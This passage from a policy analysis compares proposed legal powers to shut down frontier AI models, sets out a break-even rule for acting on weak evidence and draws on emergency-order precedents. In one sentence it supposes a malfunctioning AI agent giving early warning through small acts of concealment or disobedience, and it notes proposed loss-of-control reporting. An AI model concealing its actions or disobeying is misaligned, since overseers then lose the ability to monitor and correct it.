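Congress could also override much of the plan. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would displace state rules on outside audits and incident reports. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could regulate a developer's "capacity to shut down a model". California could then require an off switch, but it might not be able to let a state official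 decide when to use it.

### A dangerous ability found before any harm

These triggers would produce different results if testers found a danger early. Suppose an outside tester finds, a week before a model's release, that the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon and that its safeguards don't prevent this. Nobody has been hurt, and the developer refuses to delay.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could do nothing at this point, because the finding comes from structured testing and the model has not caused harm, hidden anything or escaped control. Even after the release, the Secretary might have to wait until someone had used the model in an attack. Requiring an incident first is better suited to a malfunctioning agent, which may give some warning through small acts of concealment or disobedience before it does serious damage.

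Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could go to court before anyone was harmed. It would have difficulty proving that the risk was imminent, because a test can show what a model can do but not whether anyone is about to use it that way. Commerce could argue that the risk becomes imminent when the model is released. If the judge disagreed, the government would need evidence of an actual plot. Without a quick temporary order, the developer could release the model, or publish its weights, before the judge ruled.

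The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, fits this case best because the government could block the release after judging the model unsafe. The reported power concerns releases and may not cover models already in use, so it might work less well if the tester found the problem a week after release.

In California, the result would depend on how the legislature defined an emergency. The state might not need the shutdown power if its baseline standards required models to pass a test before release, because releasing a model that failed would then be illegal. The harder task would be choosing the test and the passing score.

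| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Trigger | Could the tester's finding be enough? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred | No | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if the judge accepts that the risk is imminent | Not introduced; Anthropic promised revisions in October |
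| Senate draft | The federal government, subject to court challenge | A judgment that the model is unsafe | Probably, before release | No published text; talks reportedly on hold |
| California's recommendations | A state authority | An emergency, not yet defined | Depends on the definition | Recommendations only |

The AI Kill Switch Act faces the same early January deadline as the FRONTIER Act. Lieu said in August that he wanted it passed by the end of 2026. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause requires an express reference to section 8 and the AI Kill Switch Act does not contain one.

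California may act first. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that states have a moral duty to protect their residents unless Congress acts. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least treat it as a minimum that states could exceed.

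## Speed, error and appeal compared across the cases

Of the two proposals, only the AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go straight to court, and only the FRONTIER Act would end an order automatically. The table compares both with the June order and the older emergency powers.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Notice before the order | Time limit | First independent review | Who must prove what |
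|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter (June 2026) | Risk to national security or of foreign military use | Commerce Secretary | None required | None | A court, if someone sues; none ruled | No burden stated; the company could only apply for a license |
| FDA clinical hold | Unreasonable risk to patients, or too little information to judge it | FDA division director | FDA normally discusses the problem first | None | A federal court, with no deadline | The sponsor must satisfy FDA |
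| DEA temporary scheduling | Imminent hazard to public safety | DEA | 30 days, published | 2 years, plus 1 | A criminal court if charged; otherwise after a permanent rule | DEA must make findings on abuse and health risk |
| FAA emergency certificate order | An emergency in air safety | FAA | None | None | NTSB judge, within 5 days of a request | The judge first assumes that the FAA's facts are true |
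| FAA grounding | An emergency in air safety | FAA | None | None | Federal appeals court; 60 days to petition | The airline must show that the order is unlawful |
| EPA emergency suspension | Imminent hazard that cannot wait for a hearing | Head of EPA | None | 90 days, unless EPA moves to cancel | Federal district court, immediately | The manufacturer must show that the order is arbitrary |
| OSHA emergency standard | Grave danger, and a standard is necessary | OSHA | None | 6 months | Federal appeals court, immediately | OSHA must support both findings |
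| EU interim measures, Article 5(3) | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | European Commission | Usually 10 working days; none if urgent | None | EU courts; suing does not suspend the order | The Commission needs an initial case |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | Preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Notice and a chance to fix, unless too urgent | 45 days | Federal district court, only after a final order | Commerce needs "adequate evidence" at a hearing |
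| AI Kill Switch Act order | An incident that has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | None required | None | Federal appeals court; 60 days to petition | Not specified |

Only OSHA's power has both an immediate route to a judge and a firm end date.

Agencies seem to use these powers more where courts interfere less. FDA's drug center issues hundreds of holds a year, and the FAA closed hundreds of emergency cases a year in the 1990s. OSHA has issued 11 emergency standards since 1970, and EPA has issued only a handful of emergency suspensions. Strict review may discourage weak orders, justified orders or both. But the comparison is rough, because a hold affects one sponsor and a certificate order affects one pilot, while a workplace standard affects whole industries that can afford to sue. An order against a frontier model would fall between these, since it would bind one company but disrupt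 millions of users.

### A rule for acting on weak evidence

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what an order costs and how much harm it prevents. Perez identifies four matters that a law on stopping must settle: the means of stopping, the authority to do it, the evidence that justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. No law in the table expresses the required evidence as a probability, but a simple calculation can supply one. It uses four quantities:

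- *p*: the chance that the model is dangerous
- *h*: the daily harm if it is dangerous and stays available
- *e*: the share of that harm that the order would prevent
- *c*: the daily cost of the order

Restricting the model is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *h* exceeds *c*, so the break-even chance *p* is *c* / (*e* × *h*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an order costs $10 million a day, a dangerous model would cause $500 million of harm a day, and the order would prevent half of that harm. The order breaks even if the chance that the model is dangerous is 10 / (0.5 × 500), or 4 percent, so a fairly weak suspicion would justify it.

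Now suppose attackers could get almost the same help from other public models, so the order would prevent only 5 percent of the harm. The break-even chance rises to 40 percent, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

Comparison with models already available is therefore central to the case for an order. Testers can give the same dangerous tasks to the jailbroken suspect model and to its public rivals, and the difference in success roughly estimates *e*. The tasks must cover the abilities officials fear, whereas Anthropic's comparison in June covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The FRONTIER Act requires no comparison, so a Secretary could arguably satisfy the bill with an order that prevented almost nothing.

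Rival models also reduce the cost of an order, because ordinary users can switch too. If the daily cost in the second example fell from $10 million to $1 million, the break-even chance would return to 4 percent. The case for an order is strongest when rivals can replace the model for ordinary work but not for the dangerous task, and weakest when they can replace it only for the dangerous task.

A narrower order can be worthwhile on much weaker evidence. If Commerce disabled only cybersecurity tasks, at a cost of $1 million a day, and still prevented 40 percent of the harm, the break-even chance would be 0.5 percent. The FRONTIER Act requires "adequate evidence" for both full shutdowns and narrow restrictions. Congress could instead require stronger evidence for broader orders.

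A broader order sometimes makes more sense. Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a jailbreak found in one lab's system may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. Suppose that an order against five such models cost $50 million a day and prevented half the harm. The break-even chance would be 20 percent, compared with 40 percent for an order against one of them. This advantage would disappear if attackers could switch to a foreign or downloaded model outside the government's reach, and the cost might exceed $50 million a day because users would have no alternative.

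The AI Kill Switch Act would skip this calculation. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text allows them only after an incident has happened, however likely the danger was beforehand.

### What a faster appeal is worth

A longer order raises the expected cost of a mistake but does not change the break-even chance, because each extra day adds to both the cost and the benefit. Suppose the model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The order then has an 80 percent chance of being mistaken, and the expected cost of that mistake is 0.8 × $10 million, or $8 million, per day. This comes to $56 million over 7 days and $360 million over the FRONTIER Act's 45 days.

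Seven days is realistic, since *Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code allows seven days in total for a pilot's challenge to an FAA emergency finding.

A hasty appeal can release a dangerous model, and the same invented figures show how much this matters. Assume that a review on day 45 would always reach the right answer, and that a review on day 7 would free every harmless model but sometimes free a dangerous one too. Before counting its mistakes, the early review saves $304 million in expected costs. Each dangerous model it wrongly frees causes $250 million a day of preventable harm for 38 days, less the $10 million a day that the order would have cost. Because the model has only a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, the early review is worthwhile as long as it wrongly frees fewer than one dangerous model in six.

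That threshold depends on how much of the harm the order prevents. If it prevents only 5 percent, the early review is worthwhile even if it lifts every order, because a 20 percent chance never justified issuing one.

A fast review does little good if the reviewer almost always sides with the agency. If an early review freed only 5 percent of harmless models, roughly AOPA's estimate of pilots' success rate, it would save about $15 million instead of $304 million. The NTSB's judges cannot check disputed facts at this stage. A reviewer of AI orders who could check just one, such as whether rival models can do the same thing, might achieve much more in the same week.

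Appeals also achieve little if the agency can reissue the order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal judge blocked the ban. According to Perez, the department withdrew that order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the contempt ruling because the injunction covered only the first order. The FRONTIER Act prevents this for provisional orders by requiring materially different facts for a second one.

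The Clean Air Act offers a compromise between requiring a judge's approval beforehand and allowing a long wait for review afterwards. Perez explains that EPA must normally ask a court to stop dangerous pollution, but can issue its own order for up to 60 days if a lawsuit is impracticable. A similar AI law would let the government act at once in an emergency, but the order would lapse unless officials persuaded a judge.

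### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows the true chance that a model is dangerous, and officials may not be able to tell 3 percent from 10 percent. They can still use the rule if every plausible figure lies on the same side of the break-even chance. If the figures lie on both sides, officials know which question to test next. The FAA's dropped cases and the DEA's lapsed bans give each agency a rough idea of how often its suspicions turn out to be right. The only comparable American order on an AI model ended without a finding.

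If an official claims that a model could cause $50 billion of harm a day, the break-even chance in the first example falls to 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500. Almost any suspicion would then justify a shutdown. A law therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence that does not fall as the claimed harm grows, and someone outside the agency should check the estimate of harm.

Comparing costs day by day is misleading when harm is irreversible. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's weights, and a 30-day delay for testing would cost $300 million. If the model is dangerous, publication would cause $250 million of preventable harm every day for a year, about $91 billion in total. The delay is then worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about a third of 1 percent, assuming the tests would detect the danger and no equally dangerous model appeared during the year.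 An order before publication can therefore be justified on evidence that would be far too weak for an order against a hosted model.

After publication, an order is harder to justify. If it would prevent less than 2 percent of the harm, the break-even chance in the original example exceeds 100 percent, so even certainty would not justify the order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, faced a similar problem in 2021, when it ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. Perez notes that outsiders cannot easily confirm such a deletion, so the FTC relied on the company's sworn statement.

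An order can also create danger. In 2013, firefighters in Nantes, Quebec, shut down a burning locomotive's engine, which cut the air supply to the train's brakes. The unattended oil train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Similarly, hospitals or security teams may depend on a model that officials switch off. The June order also took Mythos 5 from organizations that were using it to find and repair software flaws. If defenders prevented more harm with a model than attackers could cause with it, *e* would be negative and no order against it would be worthwhile.

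Finally, the rule assumes that officials want to minimize total harm. Some may want to punish a company or help its rival, while others may avoid using a power because they fear blame for a mistake. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its escalator stop buttons because it worried about pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Officials with bad motives can choose figures that support their decision, but requiring them to write the figures down would give a reviewer something specific to check.

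### Better evidence, sooner

An early-warning system could improve these estimates before an emergency. Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research in Berkeley, proposes one for AI systems that companies use internally. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would rank the reports and pass them to expert groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and model theft. Each group would agree beforehand on responses such as isolating a system from the network or revoking access to it.

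Mehta also proposes measures of how far the evidence can be trusted. One adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking a model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. An hour of outside testing counts fully if the tester has the model's weights, but only a fifth as much through the public interface. Mehta calls these access values illustrative and acknowledges that a heavily tested model is not necessarily safer. The measure would still help in disputes like June's, where each side cited tests without a common way to compare their depth.

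Another measure estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong by multiplying its training compute by its autonomy and its reach. It resembles *h* in the break-even rule but omits the chance that the model is dangerous. Neither measure could therefore trigger an order by itself. Companies might also pad their testing hours by repeatedly attacking the same weaknesses, and Mehta suggests discounting those hours.

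For now, the American version would have to rely on voluntary reports. Mehta proposes that BIS receive them and CAISI evaluate them, but neither has a legal mandate to require reports of AI incidents or to enforce a response. CAISI's mandate has also moved toward standards and innovation since 2025.

Better warnings do not guarantee better decisions. In 2014, operators at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas received several high-pressure alarms but blamed a familiar drainage problem, and a toxic gas release killed four workers. Perez also cites a study finding that pilots make the required go-around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Agreeing on responses in advance could reduce the second kind of failure, because officials would not first have to argue about whether to act, but it would not help people who had misread the alarm.

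### What made an order end well

Orders ended most cleanly when the regulator stated a condition for ending them and someone could check whether it had been met. This was true of the 737 MAX 9 grounding, Italy's order against ChatGPT and the Boeing 787 grounding. The FAA grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents and let each plane fly again once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. According to Perez, the order had no end date, and the planes' return did not depend on completing the accident investigation.

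The drilling ban had an end date but no such condition. The judge called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the Interior Department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. An operator could not end the ban for its own rig by proving it safe. Perez cites research by Amanda Hale estimating that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent. Rigs left the area, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself would have reduced drilling without any ban, so these losses overstate the ban's effect. They still suggest that the daily cost *c* can continue after an order ends, which makes a long mistaken order worse than the simple calculation implies.

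A fix can also replace a shutdown. In 2023 the federal regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer driver-assistance feature, and the company repaired them with a software update that added warnings and restrictions, without taking any cars off the road. A regulator could likewise set a deadline for repairing a hosted AI model and order a shutdown only if the company missed it. That would be reckless if attackers were already causing serious harm, but it would have suited a flaw as limited as the one Anthropic described.

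Perez regards the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a structured reopening conditioned on evidence. That description is generous, because Commerce had not announced beforehand what result would be enough. The company learned the condition by negotiating, so the next developer cannot rely on it.

### Compliance without a ruling

Companies often gave regulators what they wanted before any tribunal could examine the evidence. TikTok suspended its rewards program two days after the European Commission threatened an order, and Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys after resisting for a weekend. Dinoseb's manufacturers gave up their registrations before a cancellation hearing. Anthropic received a formal order but negotiated instead of suing.

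Perez writes that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 under protest, and that the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had similar arrangements by May 2026. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after announcing it.

These companies had sensible reasons to comply. A brief concession costs less than a lawsuit, and a company that needs a regulator's cooperation next year has more to lose than the product at issue. Informal pressure can also be better for everyone than an order because it is quick and easy to adjust. Some companies may comply because they agree with the regulator.

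An informal request has no legal trigger, time limit or burden of proof, and usually leaves nothing to appeal. Weak evidence goes undetected, and even a well-founded request doesn't set a standard that other developers could follow. Pressure also works better on companies that deal regularly with the government than on an anonymous group that has already published a model's weights. Regulators could therefore restrict the most cooperative developers while leaving more dangerous ones alone.

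The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to report to Congress at least twice a year on emergency orders and the outcomes of hearings and lawsuits, but not on requests that companies accepted. Congress could require the reports to include these requests, with the reasons and an expiry date for each, and let officials put sensitive details in a classified annex. Companies could still accept any request.
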